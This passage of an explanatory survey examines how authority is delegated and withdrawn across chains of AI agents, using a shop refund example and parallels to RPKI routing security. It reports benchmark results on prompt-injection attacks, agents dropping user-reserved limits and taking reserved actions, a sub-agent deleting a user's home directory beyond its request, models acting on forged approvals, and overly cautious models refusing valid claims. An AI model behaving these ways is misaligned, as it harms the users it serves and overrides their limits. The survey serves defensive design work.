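Some harmful results come from calls that are harmless one at a time. An agent that may read confidential documents and send outside email can combine the two to leak a document. Muruaga therefore gives each scope four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D) and forbidden combinations of actions (X). When an agent delegates, a program combines its scope with the limits on the new agent's role:

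S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent keeps only the permissions found in both scopes and inherits every prohibition found in either. Budgets also carry over, including what earlier agents have already spent. Muruaga proves that, under these rules, the resources a compromised agent can reach never increase from one hop to the next. The software gave the expected answer in all 99 test chains of two to eight hops, allowing 23 and refusing 76.

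Muruaga ran a broader test with the 1,054 attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, assuming that the model had already obeyed the attacker. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When he removed one forbidden pair from the rules, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded, so the result depends on someone anticipating every dangerous combination.

The other 510 attacks did harm directly, often with a single call, and 60.4% of them still succeeded. The unwanted $150 refund is an attack of this kind. The shop could forbid refunds in any session where an agent has read text written by a customer, but that would also block many legitimate refunds, because the complaint itself is written by a customer.

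The limits also made the agent less likely to complete the user's task. On AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points with every limit in force, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve sensitive calls.

### Grants revoked in the middle of a task

A chain that is within its limits can later lose its authority. If P's permission to refund order 4417 comes only from Alice, and the shop revokes her authority, P should stop. If the shop had also given P the same permission directly, P may continue. Before the revocation, a list of who may do what would be identical in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether P should stop.

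Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ResidualAuth* how much such a list can leave out. If the shop authorises one party, who authorises the next, and so on through N parties, there are N(N−1)/2 possible extra grants that skip ahead in the chain without changing anyone's current permissions. Any of them could determine whether someone keeps access after a later revocation. With ten parties, a system has to keep track of 45 yes-or-no facts for a single permission.

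They then tested language models on pairs of histories with the same question, revocation and current permissions, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it got both right. From short extracts of the events, three open-weight models got none of 16 pairs right and a fourth got two. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 right from the full history and none from extracts, which left out the deciding fact and so were identical for the two histories in each pair.

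Keeping notes did not fully solve this. Two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, read the events in batches and updated their own notes. Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 4 got 61, compared with 94 and 88 when they received an exact list of the grants. The exact list would have fit in the space they had for notes.

A program that holds the exact record can block a bad call even when the model is wrong. In one run of 128 cases, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all eight went through because the check was only advisory. In a separate run with a mandatory check, it again attempted eight, and the program blocked them all. Choi and colleagues did not test the program with an out-of-date record.

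### Whether to limit delegation itself

Alice's grant allows two handovers after P receives it. Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that limits like this often make systems less secure. Suppose someone has permission to read and update a database but may not delegate. They want to run a program they only half trust, and it only needs to read the database. Since they can't give it a narrower token, they may give it their own. The program can then update the database in their name, and the log won't show which of them made a change. If the system prevents people from sharing tokens, they can still pass the program's requests on as their own.

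A fixed limit on handovers can also cause problems when a business changes. If R's company adds a fraud-checking agent between R and F, the two handovers Alice allowed are used up before the job reaches F. R's company might then let the new agent use R's key, and the shop would mistake the two agents for one.

The reason to limit handovers is that an attacker might compromise any agent added to the chain, a risk that Muruaga attaches to each hop. Suresh and Gao reduce the number of remaining handovers each time, so no chain can grow without end. A limit adds little for Alice's refund, because her grant already caps the loss at $200 however many agents take part, and the limit only makes that loss less likely. It is worth more where a single misuse would be expensive, such as with access to a payroll.

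Karp would replace the ban with a request not to delegate, and would ask anyone who delegates anyway to record a reason. He expects most people to comply unless the policy stops them from doing their jobs. Employees may behave this way, but planted text can lead an agent to ignore a request. The shop could let an agent ask Alice for another handover when its chain reaches the limit, which would give R's company an alternative to sharing a key.

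## When agents reword what was signed

A prefix normally reaches the last router exactly as the origin announced it, but agents reword a task as they pass it along. Each agent reads the instruction, decides which part to hand on, and writes a new message for the next agent. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from this rewriting, so an organization can't simply forbid it.

### A condition lost in three hops

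Suppose Alice's instruction had been "refund up to $200 on order 4417 if the goods were damaged". The customer says they were. Nobody has planted any text, and each party signs what it sends:

| Hop | Signed message | The condition |
|---|---|---|
| Alice to P | Refund up to $200 on order 4417 if the goods were damaged | Stated |
| P to R | Customer reports damage to order 4417. Check the history and arrange a refund of up to $200 | Now a customer's report |
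| R to F | Order 4417 confirmed, damage claim on file. Refund $200 | Apparently settled |

R did confirm that the order exists. Nothing in the input to F's model indicates that a question is still unanswered, so the model calls the refund tool to issue $200.

All three signatures verify, because each covers only the words its signer wrote. The amount, the order and the expiry time also fall within Alice's signed grant, which has no field for the condition of the goods. If the parcel arrived intact, the shop has lost $200, and its records show that all three agents stayed within their limits.

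*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of loss "constraint drift". By the paper's definition, a limit stays in force only if it is available at the point of action, attached to the authority behind the action, checkable against the action's effect, and possible to reconstruct afterwards. Alice's condition fails the first three tests at the refund tool and passes the fourth only if someone kept her original message.

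### How often delegation drops a limit

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 600 simulated office tasks, none of which contained an attack. Each task combined work the agents should do with actions the user had reserved. In one, the agents had to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved. They had access to the tool for issuing payments throughout.

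Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and networks of equal agents did so in 0.7%. In hierarchies, where supervisors split up the work and pass it down to workers, the figure was 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed 97.1% of tasks, against about 86% for the other arrangements, so developers have a good reason to use them. The rate of reserved actions rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. Deeper hierarchies also had more handovers and tool calls, so depth may not be the whole cause.

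An AI judge read the records to find where each limit had disappeared. More than seven in ten losses happened at the first handover, regardless of how many levels the hierarchy had. The extra levels mostly gave agents more opportunities to act on a loss that had already happened. So in Alice's chain, P's message to R would be the most important one to check. The judge missed about one in six of the losses that people had marked in a sample, so its count may be too low.

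The model that drops a limit is often not the one that breaks it. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped or weakened the limit in 44.7% of runs but rarely took the reserved action. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, did so in only 1.2% of runs. When Sol led a hierarchy and Nano did the work, reserved actions occurred in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% when Sol did both jobs. Companies have a reason to choose this pairing because small models cost less to run, but testing Sol alone would not have revealed this risk.

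Xu and colleagues also recount a case from July 2026. A user asked a Codex coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised.

### Three remedies and what they cost

The shop could send Alice's signed sentence along with every handover, so that F reads her condition next to R's summary. This is easy to add, but every company in the chain then sees her whole message, including anything that doesn't concern them. No simple program can evaluate the sentence either, so a model still has to decide, for example, whether a crushed box around an intact kettle counts as damage.

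Another remedy is to turn the condition into a field that the tool can check, such as "requires a damage record for order 4417 signed by the warehouse". The tool then refuses the refund if the record is missing, whatever R wrote. The shop first has to define the field, give Alice a form to fill in, and get the warehouse to produce the records. A condition that fits none of the fields still has to be written in prose.

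Experiments by Xu and colleagues bear on where to keep such limits. A separate model read the user's request and the list of tools, and wrote one rule for each tool. The rule stated which calls were acceptable and whether the agents could use the tool now, only after approval, or never. A program then checked each call and allowed it, refused it or asked for confirmation. Xu and colleagues tried this in two forms:

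- With a stored policy, the program checked every call against the original rules, which it kept outside the chain.
- With a carried policy, each agent handed the next one a copy of the rules, subject to attenuation.

The carried policy stopped every reserved action. It also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the work required and lowered the completion rate by up to 36.3 percentage points. Agents could not foresee what later agents would need, so they narrowed the rules too far. The stored policy let some reserved actions through, but it blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and changed completion by no more than 4.5 points. It also added less to the text the models processed, 6.6–19.3% compared with 16.2–42.0% for the carried policy.

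Attenuation guarantees that authority never grows, but it doesn't guarantee that enough is left to do the job. For Alice's refund, the tool should at least read her own grant, and her agents should narrow that grant only where they have a definite reason. For example, P knows that R needs to read one order, but it may not know which payment methods F will have to use.

The shop could also ask Alice again. F's call would pause while she reviews the amount, her original condition and the fact that no damage record exists. Her answer would also settle the question of the crushed box. Asking takes her time and delays the refund, and if the shop asks about every payment, she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. The shop also has to base the question on her grant and the actual call. If R drafts it, she may see "Confirm refund for damaged goods?", which repeats the mistake she is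 supposed to catch. The tests by Xu and colleagues leave out most of these drawbacks, because in the main runs the software automatically approved every request for confirmation.

Sometimes a trusted record already contains the answer, so nobody needs to interrupt Alice. The four open-weight models that Choi and colleagues tested did badly when given only short extracts of past events, but they got 15 or 16 of the 16 pairs right when a trusted system also indicated whether the action was currently allowed.

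A sensible shop would use all three. It would put amounts and order numbers in fields, keep Alice's words for whatever does not fit a field, and ask her before taking an expensive or irreversible action that depends on those words.

### Three graphs and an authority cut

A reworded message can change what an agent does without changing who has authority. In their October 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues keep these matters apart by describing a system of agents with three graphs:

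- The communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorisation graph lists the groups of signers whose joint approval permits an action.
- The execution graph shows which agents can request an action and whether the tool checks for proof before carrying it out.

In the refund example, R appears in the communication graph because it passes messages to F. R does not appear in the authorisation graph because the shop gave it no right to approve refunds. F appears in the execution graph because it can call the refund tool.

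From the authorisation graph Zhu and colleagues derive a number called the authority cut, the smallest group of signers an attacker would have to compromise to obtain a valid proof of a false claim:

κ(x) = min |Q|, taken over all groups Q whose signatures permit action x

Suppose the shop requires any two of Alice, her supervisor and an accountant to approve refunds above $1,000. The smallest group that can approve one has two members, so the cut is two. An attacker who takes over only Alice's account cannot produce a valid proof, but one who also takes over the accountant's can. If Alice could approve alone, the cut would be one. Adding ten agents between P and F would not change the cut in either case, because none of them can sign an approval.

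The cut is reliable only if each signer controls a separate key and honest signers don't approve false claims without support. If Alice and her supervisor share a login, someone who steals the password can produce both signatures. The cut also doesn't protect against a lost condition, because a condition can be lost without any signer being compromised.

### The same proof in different words

Zhu and colleagues then tested each part of this account separately. As in their test of unproved claims, the model had no way to tell whether an approval was real.

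Zhu and colleagues sent messages through different arrangements of relaying agents while keeping the final wording fixed, using 120 tasks, four models and 12,480 calls. None of the 27 comparisons between arrangements showed a difference of at least ten percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The researchers caution that this does not prove the arrangements equivalent.

In another experiment, on 30 tasks, the relays could rewrite the message. The table compares arrangements A and D under one approval policy. It gives the rate of actions carried out on false claims in D minus the rate in A, in percentage points, alongside the same comparison with fixed wording.

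| Model | Fixed wording | Relays could rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | −33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 | −16.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +6.7 |

A repeat run on the same tasks gave a similar pattern. Even in arrangement D, valid proofs got through in at least 97.5% of cases. The models' decisions changed although the signed part of the message had arrived.

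The rewording probably explains much of this, because the arrangement mattered little when the wording stayed fixed. But the arrangements differed in several ways besides length, so developers cannot use the results to estimate how much risk each extra hop adds. No large difference appeared in three or more models, so the results also don't justify recommending one arrangement in general.

### Signs of authority

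The test of unproved claims was part of a larger experiment on proposed actions, in which Zhu and colleagues varied the evidence shown with a claim over 60 tasks and 1,800 calls. These are the percentages of false claims on which each model chose to act:

| Evidence shown with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0.0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
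| A verified identity without authority to approve | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.3 |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope evidence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.7 |
| Metadata that confers no authority | 0.0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

Nemotron became more cautious when it saw a verified identity, but no more accurate. It stopped acting on false claims, but it also stopped acting on true ones, which it had previously acted on 56.7% of the time. Claude never acted on a true claim either, so a company using it this way would have to handle a confirmation request for every expense.

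Verified identity had the opposite effect in an earlier 24-task experiment that combined it with delegated authority. Claude's rate of acting on false claims rose by 33.3–41.7 percentage points and Nemotron's by 33.3–37.5, with similar rises for true claims. The signed delegation made both models more likely to act, though it contained no information about whether the claim was true.

### Invalid proofs and false claims

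The experiment with invalid proofs covered 48 tasks, with 240 false claims for each model. GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of these trials, Claude in none, Nemotron in 52.1% and Llama in 54.2%. The tool's check blocked every request, as its rules required, so the blocking rate doesn't measure anything about the models.

A model sees a description of a proof and cannot verify the signature itself. In a further test of ten kinds of defect, only the reuse of an old proof made at least three of the models much less likely to request the action. After 257 refusals, the experimenters gave the models an up-to-date official record, and the models chose a safe next step every time. This is encouraging for shops that give a reason when they refuse a request, although these models also received the right answer.

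False claims are harder to handle when they come with valid proofs. When one signature was enough and an attacker controlled the signer, Claude proposed the action on 40.0% of false claims, up from zero when no signer was compromised. Requiring two of three signatures reduced this to 3.3%, even with two signers compromised, but Claude then acted on only 0.8% of true claims. Nemotron proposed the action on 40–50% of false claims when no signer was compromised and no valid proof could exist.

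Zhu and colleagues tested the authority cut with the tool's check in place, using 80 tasks and 960 calls. No false claim led to an action when the number of compromised signers was below the cut. Once it reached the cut, every false claim did, because the signatures were genuine.

This last result comes from Llama alone. Claude and Nemotron produced correctly formatted answers in the pilot but failed the behavioral checks, which excluded some models for being cautious. The study therefore selected Llama partly because it behaved in the expected way. Llama had also requested the action in more than half of the invalid-proof trials, so its perfect record below the cut does not indicate how it behaves elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues tried an experiment covering all three graphs at once, but discarded it because the relaying agents' messages failed a format check.

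### What developers tell their models

Developers also use training to try to influence how models treat relayed authority. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It lists three kinds of principal, or party whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, operators who build products with Claude, and users. Tool results, documents and emails are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat instructions inside them as information rather than as commands it must obey.

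The same applies to answers that sub-agents send back to a Claude orchestrator. If P were a Claude model and R reported that Alice had approved $2,000, P should treat this as a report and decide how much to trust it.

But an orchestrator acts as the operator or user for its sub-agents. If R were F's orchestrator, F would receive the instruction to refund $2,000 as coming from a principal. The rule is strongest for messages travelling back up a chain, though, and the false approval in Alice's case travels down.

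Another passage covers user messages that contain text supposedly from the operator or Anthropic. Without verification, Claude should be wary of giving such text more than a user's level of trust, but it can be less wary if the text is an instruction to be more cautious. This rule would work much like attenuation if applied to relayed approvals. F could accept an unverified message that Alice had lowered the limit to $100, but should look for proof before accepting a message that she had raised it.

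OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It also covers incomplete instructions, which an agent may have to fill in while controlling the effects of its actions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision added a subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the new guidance also covers context from tools.

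Both companies rank the parties who may give instructions. Anthropic's passage on context focuses on whether an input can give Claude orders, while OpenAI's new one focuses on what the context reveals about people's intentions. Anthropic's question is the safer starting point for a relayed approval, because a line in the order history may be some evidence that Alice wanted to pay $2,000 without being her permission to pay it.

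In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He says many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A plausible approval that nobody can verify is one such case.

Neither company promises that its models will comply. KIberblick quotes OpenAI as writing that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic warns in the preface to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document's ideals.

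The experiments above were not designed to test these documents, but they give some indication. Claude's refusal to act on unsigned approvals fits Anthropic's guidance, although Claude also refused unsigned approvals that were true. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at preserving limits. Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the model is too eager to finish and treats an action as permitted unless the user has clearly forbidden it. But in their tasks the user always explicitly reserved the actions, and Sol often left the restriction out when it briefed other agents. Rules about which incoming messages to believe do little to stop a model from leaving a limit out of the messages it writes.

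### Checks outside the model and judgement inside it

The main reason to put the final decision outside the model is that models differ so much, whereas a check in front of the refund tool gives the same result whichever model makes the call. OpenAI does not rely only on training for its always-on agents, called dots. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts.

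An enforcement point can check only what someone has put into a form it can read. It can compare $2,000 with $200, but it can't determine from a photograph whether a dent in a kettle matters. Adding a "damaged" field doesn't necessarily help. If R's model fills it in after reading the customer's complaint, the tool will treat the model's guess as fact, and the check will look stricter than it is.

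The stored policy in Xu and colleagues' experiments partly addresses this problem. A model still interpreted the user's request, but it did so before any agent had reworded it, and it took no part in the task. A program then applied the resulting policy to every call. The system distinguished reserved actions from required work with a balanced accuracy of 97.7–99.2%. Because the model read only the request and the tools' names and descriptions, a planted delivery note would not have reached it, though a misleading tool description might have. The experiments included no attackers, so they tested neither case.

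Models therefore have to do part of the job, but that is a poor reason to leave the limits to them as well. The refund tool can enforce the $200 limit, the order number and the deadline without understanding the complaint. F's model can assess the photograph, and if it misjudges the dent, the shop loses at most $200. For larger sums, the shop would also want independent evidence of the damage. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar combination of verified sources, authority for the specific action and a separate check of the facts, but they have not tested it. The shop would still have to decide whether its tool accepts the warehouse's, the courier's or the customer's account of the damage.

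## Who may issue authority and who may withdraw it

A signed damage record is useful only if the shop has decided to trust whoever signed it, and ROAs and grants depend on a similar decision. A verifier can check a signature against a certificate, then that certificate against the one above it, until it reaches a certificate with nothing above it. The issuer of that certificate is a trust anchor, whose key the verifier accepts without further proof. Anyone who controls the key, or an account that can use it, can issue authority and withdraw it.

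### The registries at the top of the RPKI

The RPKI's certificates follow the path by which organisations receive their addresses, from the five regional registries through national registries and internet providers to individual holders. *An Infrastructure to Support Secure Internet Routing* (Lepinski and Kent, 2012) describes this design, in which each certificate ties a public key to a set of addresses, and its holder can issue further certificates and ROAs only for addresses in that set.

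The design works because the supply of addresses is finite, each block has one holder at a time, and the registries had recorded the holders long before anyone issued certificates. Lepinski and Kent therefore treat certification as an extension of the registries' existing work. Since the certificates don't have to prove anyone's name, a registry can identify a holder by a customer number and avoid the cost and legal risk of checking identities.

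The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority sits above the registries but does not run a common root for the RPKI. Each registry has its own trust anchor, and networks normally accept all five. Each anchor's certificate covers every internet address, not just the addresses its registry manages. As APNIC's *A solution to the concerns about the current RPKI Trust Anchor configuration* (2025) explains, one registry could therefore issue a ROA for addresses that another manages. If that registry named AS 64510 in a ROA for the hosting company's prefix, the impostor's announcement would be valid, because a single matching ROA is enough.

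In September 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius placed AFRINIC, the African internet address registry, under receivership. Snijders told other operators that this had made him rethink how far to trust the registries (*constraining RPKI Trust Anchors*, 2023). He now proposes that each network limit the addresses it will accept from each registry's trust anchor (*Constraining RPKI Trust Anchors*, 2026), and the five registries have drafted their own specification. Such limits would confine a registry's mistakes to its own region, but they would not catch a false record issued by the registry responsible for those addresses.

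### Orange España, January 2024

On 3 January 2024 an intruder logged in to Orange España's account at RIPE NCC, the European registry, using the password "ripeadmin", which had appeared in a public leak of stolen credentials. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reconstructs what the intruder did with the account.

The first changes came at 09:28 UTC and did little harm. One new ROA named the right network, AS 12479, for 149.74.0.0/16, but set a maximum length of 16, which invalidated the smaller blocks that Orange announced from that prefix. Minutes later someone added ROAs for the smaller blocks but missed one, 149.74.172.0/22. Over four hours, the share of monitoring points that could reach it fell to as little as 20%.

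The serious damage began in the early afternoon, with ROAs that assigned Orange's addresses to an unrelated network, AS 49581. Two of them covered the blocks 85.48.0.0/12 and 90.160.0.0/12, from which Orange announced more than a thousand routes. No ROA had covered those routes before, so their status was "not found" and other networks accepted them. The new ROAs covered them but named the wrong network, which made them invalid. Large carriers that reject invalid routes dropped them, and the number of Orange's routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400.

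*Signed but not secure* (2024), which uses data from the monitoring service bgp.tools, estimates from the certificates that the intruder signed the false records at about 13:50. Networks began to drop the routes at 14:11, in stages, because each one refreshes its copy of the ROAs on its own schedule. Orange regained control of the account and published correct ROAs shortly before 18:00, and most networks took about an hour to restore the routes. Most of Orange España's roughly nine million customers lost access to many websites for three to four hours.

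The outage happened without anyone forging a signature or breaking into a router. APNIC's article argues that the RPKI was no more to blame than a router would be if an intruder logged in and switched it off. That is fair, but a stolen router password affects one company's equipment, whereas the password in this case let the intruder change how networks around the world treated Orange.

RIPE NCC (2024), which does not discuss individual cases, reported that it had not required two-step login and that its password rules were too weak. Its investigation found 870 accounts with leaked passwords, 104 of them linked to organisations that manage addresses. It has since made two-step login compulsory.

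### The power to take a network offline

In *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013) warned that a new ROA for a large address block can invalidate many routes inside it. The RPKI's designers had assumed that issuers were honest and that attackers would target routing. Cooper and colleagues asked what would happen if an issuer made mistakes, was hacked or acted under government pressure.

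An issuer can invalidate everything beneath a certificate by revoking it, but the revocation would be conspicuous. Cooper and colleagues found a less conspicuous method. In their model, the carrier Sprint has certified addresses for a smaller provider, which has issued five ROAs, one of them for 63.174.16.0/20. Sprint replaces the provider's certificate with one that omits only 256 of those addresses. The ROA for the /20 now covers addresses that the certificate doesn't, so networks reject it. The other four still pass because none includes the missing addresses. Nothing appears on a revocation list because Sprint overwrote the certificate instead of revoking it.

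When a network loses its ROA, its route becomes "not found", which most networks still accept, so the loss alone does not take the network offline. But if Sprint also has a ROA for the larger address block that contains the network's addresses, the route becomes invalid.

The provider may have little legal recourse, particularly when the issuer is in another country. Cooper and colleagues calculated that the North American registry could invalidate ROAs in Europe and the Middle East through its certificate for Sprint. Invalidating ROAs is too coarse a method for blocking one website, because routers generally ignore address blocks smaller than a /24.

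Networks could protect themselves by using an invalid route whenever they have no valid one for the same prefix. Orange's customers would then have stayed reachable through any network that did this and still received the routes. But these networks would also accept a false /24 like the one that diverted YouTube's traffic. Amazon seems to have found a compromise. According to *Signed but not secure*, it normally rejects invalid routes but kept sending traffic to Orange because its system makes an exception when a rejection would move a lot of traffic. *Signed but not secure* advises other networks against copying this, since a complicated exception that nobody regularly tests could let in a hijack.

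*From the Consent of the Routed*, by Heilman, Cooper and colleagues in the same research group, proposes changes to the RPKI itself. An issuer would have to get signed consent from every certificate holder who would lose addresses, and each network's software would raise an alarm if addresses disappeared without it. Issuers would also link successive versions of their records, so that networks could compare copies and find out whether an issuer had shown them different records.

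In January 2014 the group saw a ROA for a Nigerian backbone network fail because its issuer had replaced the certificate above it with one for entirely different addresses. An outsider could not tell whether this was a mistake, a dispute or an agreed change. The proposal's signed consent would let outsiders identify agreed changes, though people would still have to settle the disputes.

The consent rule would not have helped Orange, because it covers taking addresses away and the intruder added ROAs. Heilman and colleagues left additions out because a network with no records in the RPKI cannot give or refuse consent. In any case, the intruder was logged in as Orange and could have consented on its behalf.

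### Who could issue authority for tasks

A registry of who may authorise which tasks would be hard to maintain because many of the sources of that authority change without anyone telling outsiders. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, traces a person's authority to a role, a contract, a legal instrument or a relationship such as parenthood. An organisation's authority may come from a statute or an agreement.

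The refund tool does not need such a registry, because the shop can set it to accept the shop's own key. R is harder because it belongs to another company. That company must decide whether a request from P carries the shop's authority to see the order history, and the shop must decide whether a handover signed with R's key came from the company it hired. Three kinds of issuer could help.

### The shop's login system

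An identity provider is a system that logs people in and confirms their identity to other services. Employers run them for their staff, and large platforms run them for the public. The shop's identity provider records that Alice handles complaints, and it can stop confirming her identity the day she leaves.

An identity provider can vouch for agents too. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes how Microsoft's Entra does this through a token exchange much like OAuth's, so the next service does not have to rely on the agent's own claims. Trujillo argues that the method fails when agents create other agents as they work, because the identity provider has no list of which agents may exist or what each may do.

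R's company is not in the shop's staff directory, so the two companies would have to connect their systems beforehand. That is reasonable for a shop with one records supplier and a contract. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, another IETF draft, objects that this approach does not extend to agents from many organisations that meet without prior arrangement. For example, if P chose a records company from a public list that morning, its systems would not yet be connected to the shop's.

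### A certificate authority for agents

Trujillo's alternative is a certificate authority that issues a certificate to each agent. Someone first writes a template for the agent, listing its permissions, the agents it may create and how long it may run. The template's owner signs it, and so does a separate policy authority after automatic checks. Agents cannot issue certificates themselves. To create another agent, P would send a request to the authority, which would check it in this order:

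1. P's certificate allows it to create agents, and this one in particular.
2. The new agent's template is registered, and nobody has revoked or disabled it.
3. P's current policy, which the owner can tighten without replacing the certificate, still allows the new agent.
4. The permissions P requests for the new agent are all ones P has.
5. P has not reached its limit on agents, and the new agent is not already running.

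The authority then issues a certificate that identifies P as the parent.

For R, the other company would sign a grant allowing the shop to use R's template, and that company's authority would run the checks and issue R's certificate. The shop would need the authority's key, either directly or through a shared or public authority that both companies trust. The last check could cause trouble for a busy supplier, because each template defines one agent, which can run only once at a time. R's company would therefore need a separate template for each simultaneous job.

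Permissions would also need a common vocabulary. The draft compares their names letter by letter and leaves their meaning to the service that enforces them, so "read:orders" might include customers' addresses at one company but not at the other. Trujillo proposes a public list of standard names, which starts out empty.

The two signatures improve on the arrangement at Orange, where one password was enough. A thief with only the owner's key could not get a change accepted alone, because the policy authority must also sign it with a different key. But the policy authority checks whether a change stays within the template, not whether the real owner wanted it, so it would countersign a harmful change within those limits.

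The larger gap is that none of these certificates mentions Alice. They could prove that the shop set up P and that R works for its supplier, but not that anyone approved a $200 refund on order 4417. Trujillo explicitly leaves it to other systems to handle human involvement and access to particular resources. The draft lists three implementations, all his own.

### Grants that Alice signs herself

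Alice could instead keep a signing key on her phone and sign each grant with it. An intruder on the shop's server could then no longer forge her approval. The tool would still need confirmation that the key is hers and that she may approve refunds, which only the shop can give. R's company would not recognize the key, and a signature from an unfamiliar key proves only that somebody signed. The grant would therefore have to come with a statement from the shop about what the key's holder may approve.

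Personal signatures fit better when the authority originates with the person. If Alice asked an agent to share her own holiday photographs, no employer would have to confirm her right to share them. The service storing them would only need to have linked her key to her account.

They are also useful for confirming a single action. Reece would let an organisation mark certain actions, such as large payments, as needing a person's decision at the time. Evidence of that decision must be tied to the exact action and work only once. No agent in the chain may remove the requirement. This assumes the agent cannot act through Alice's own login, or nobody could tell her approval from the agent's.

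In the draft, Reece requires that only a successful request use up an approval. If the tool instead marked Alice's $200 approval as used whenever anyone presented it, an attacker could send it with a request for $201. The tool would correctly refuse, but the approval would be gone, and Alice would have to approve the $200 again.

Two projects have reported to Reece on this part of the draft. Both can tie a person's approval to an exact action, but neither can yet fully carry the approval requirement along a delegation chain. R could therefore pass on a task without the instruction to ask Alice first.

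### Trusting a company for the first time

All three approaches require the shop and R's company to learn each other's keys. Reece separates this into two problems. Obtaining a key is easy, since a company can publish it where anyone can fetch it. Knowing that the key belongs to the real company is harder, because an impostor can publish a key under a similar name. Somebody has to establish once whose key it is, and no protocol can do that for them. Afterwards the company can sign each new key with the old one, so the shop doesn't have to repeat the check.

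The address registries had already made this link for their members through years of allocating addresses to them. The shop can get much the same benefit by exchanging keys with R's company when they sign their contract. For a supplier that P found that morning, the shop could allow low-risk requests, such as one for a public delivery status, but refuse to send customer records until a person has checked the company.

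Alice's refund would work best with a mixture of issuers, each vouching only for what it can verify. The shop's login system would establish her role, and the shop would sign her grant, with a confirmation from her phone for large amounts. R's company would certify R.

### Withdrawing a grant

Suppose the customer finds the missing parcel at 14:00 and Alice cancels the refund. Her grant is a signed file, and copies of it may be with P, R and F. She can't delete those copies, so the refund tool has to find out that they no longer count. It can do so in three ways:

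| Method | How the tool finds out | How long a cancelled grant still works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | It reads the time in the grant | Until that time | Long jobs need repeated renewal |
| Revocation list | It regularly downloads a signed list of cancelled grants | Until the next download | An old list is unsafe to use |
| Asking the issuer | It sends a query before each refund | Hardly at all | Every refund waits for an answer |

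The tool belongs to the shop, so asking the issuer is easy, but R's company would have to query another organisation each time P wanted a record. Reece wants services to decide without such a call, using a stored list, and to refuse requests once the list is older than a set limit. With a ten-minute limit, P could go on reading records for up to ten minutes after Alice cancelled. Trujillo says an agent's certificate should last no more than a day and must never last more than seven, and services must also check whether its issuer has revoked it.

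If a service cannot reach the list, Trujillo requires it to refuse, but routing lets traffic continue when authorisations are missing. In December 2013, files at LACNIC, the Latin American registry, expired before anyone renewed them, and Heilman and colleagues saw 4,217 authorisations disappear. The routes went from valid to "not found", so traffic could continue. A strict rule would have cut off much of a continent because of a clerical error, whereas refusing a refund only delays it until the list is available again.

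A cancellation also has to reach every later grant in the chain. In Trujillo's scheme, when one company permits another to use an agent, that permission has a number, and every certificate issued under it includes the number. If the first company withdraws the permission, the issuer can find and revoke all of those certificates. R's company could cut off the shop this way without the shop's cooperation.

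Cooper and colleagues saw such one-sided power as a danger in the RPKI, but Alice needs it because a compromised P could refuse if cancellation required its consent. The objection applies more to a platform that certifies agents for thousands of businesses. By revoking one company's certificates, the platform could stop that company's agents everywhere, much as a registry could take a network offline. Heilman and colleagues' rule, which requires either consent or a public alarm, would make more sense there.

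### A subtask that is already running

When Alice cancels at 14:00, R may be halfway through the order history. Revocation makes services refuse R's next request, provided they check at that point and not just when a session begins, but it does not stop R's program. R's company keeps whatever R has already read.

Trujillo lets the owner of a template disable it or delete it. Disabling it prevents new agents from starting but lets those already running continue until their certificates expire. Deleting it also revokes the certificate, and is permanent. Disabling is suitable for retiring an old version of R. If the shop suspected that someone had taken over R, it would need the certificate revoked at once, since a disabled R could keep working for up to seven days.

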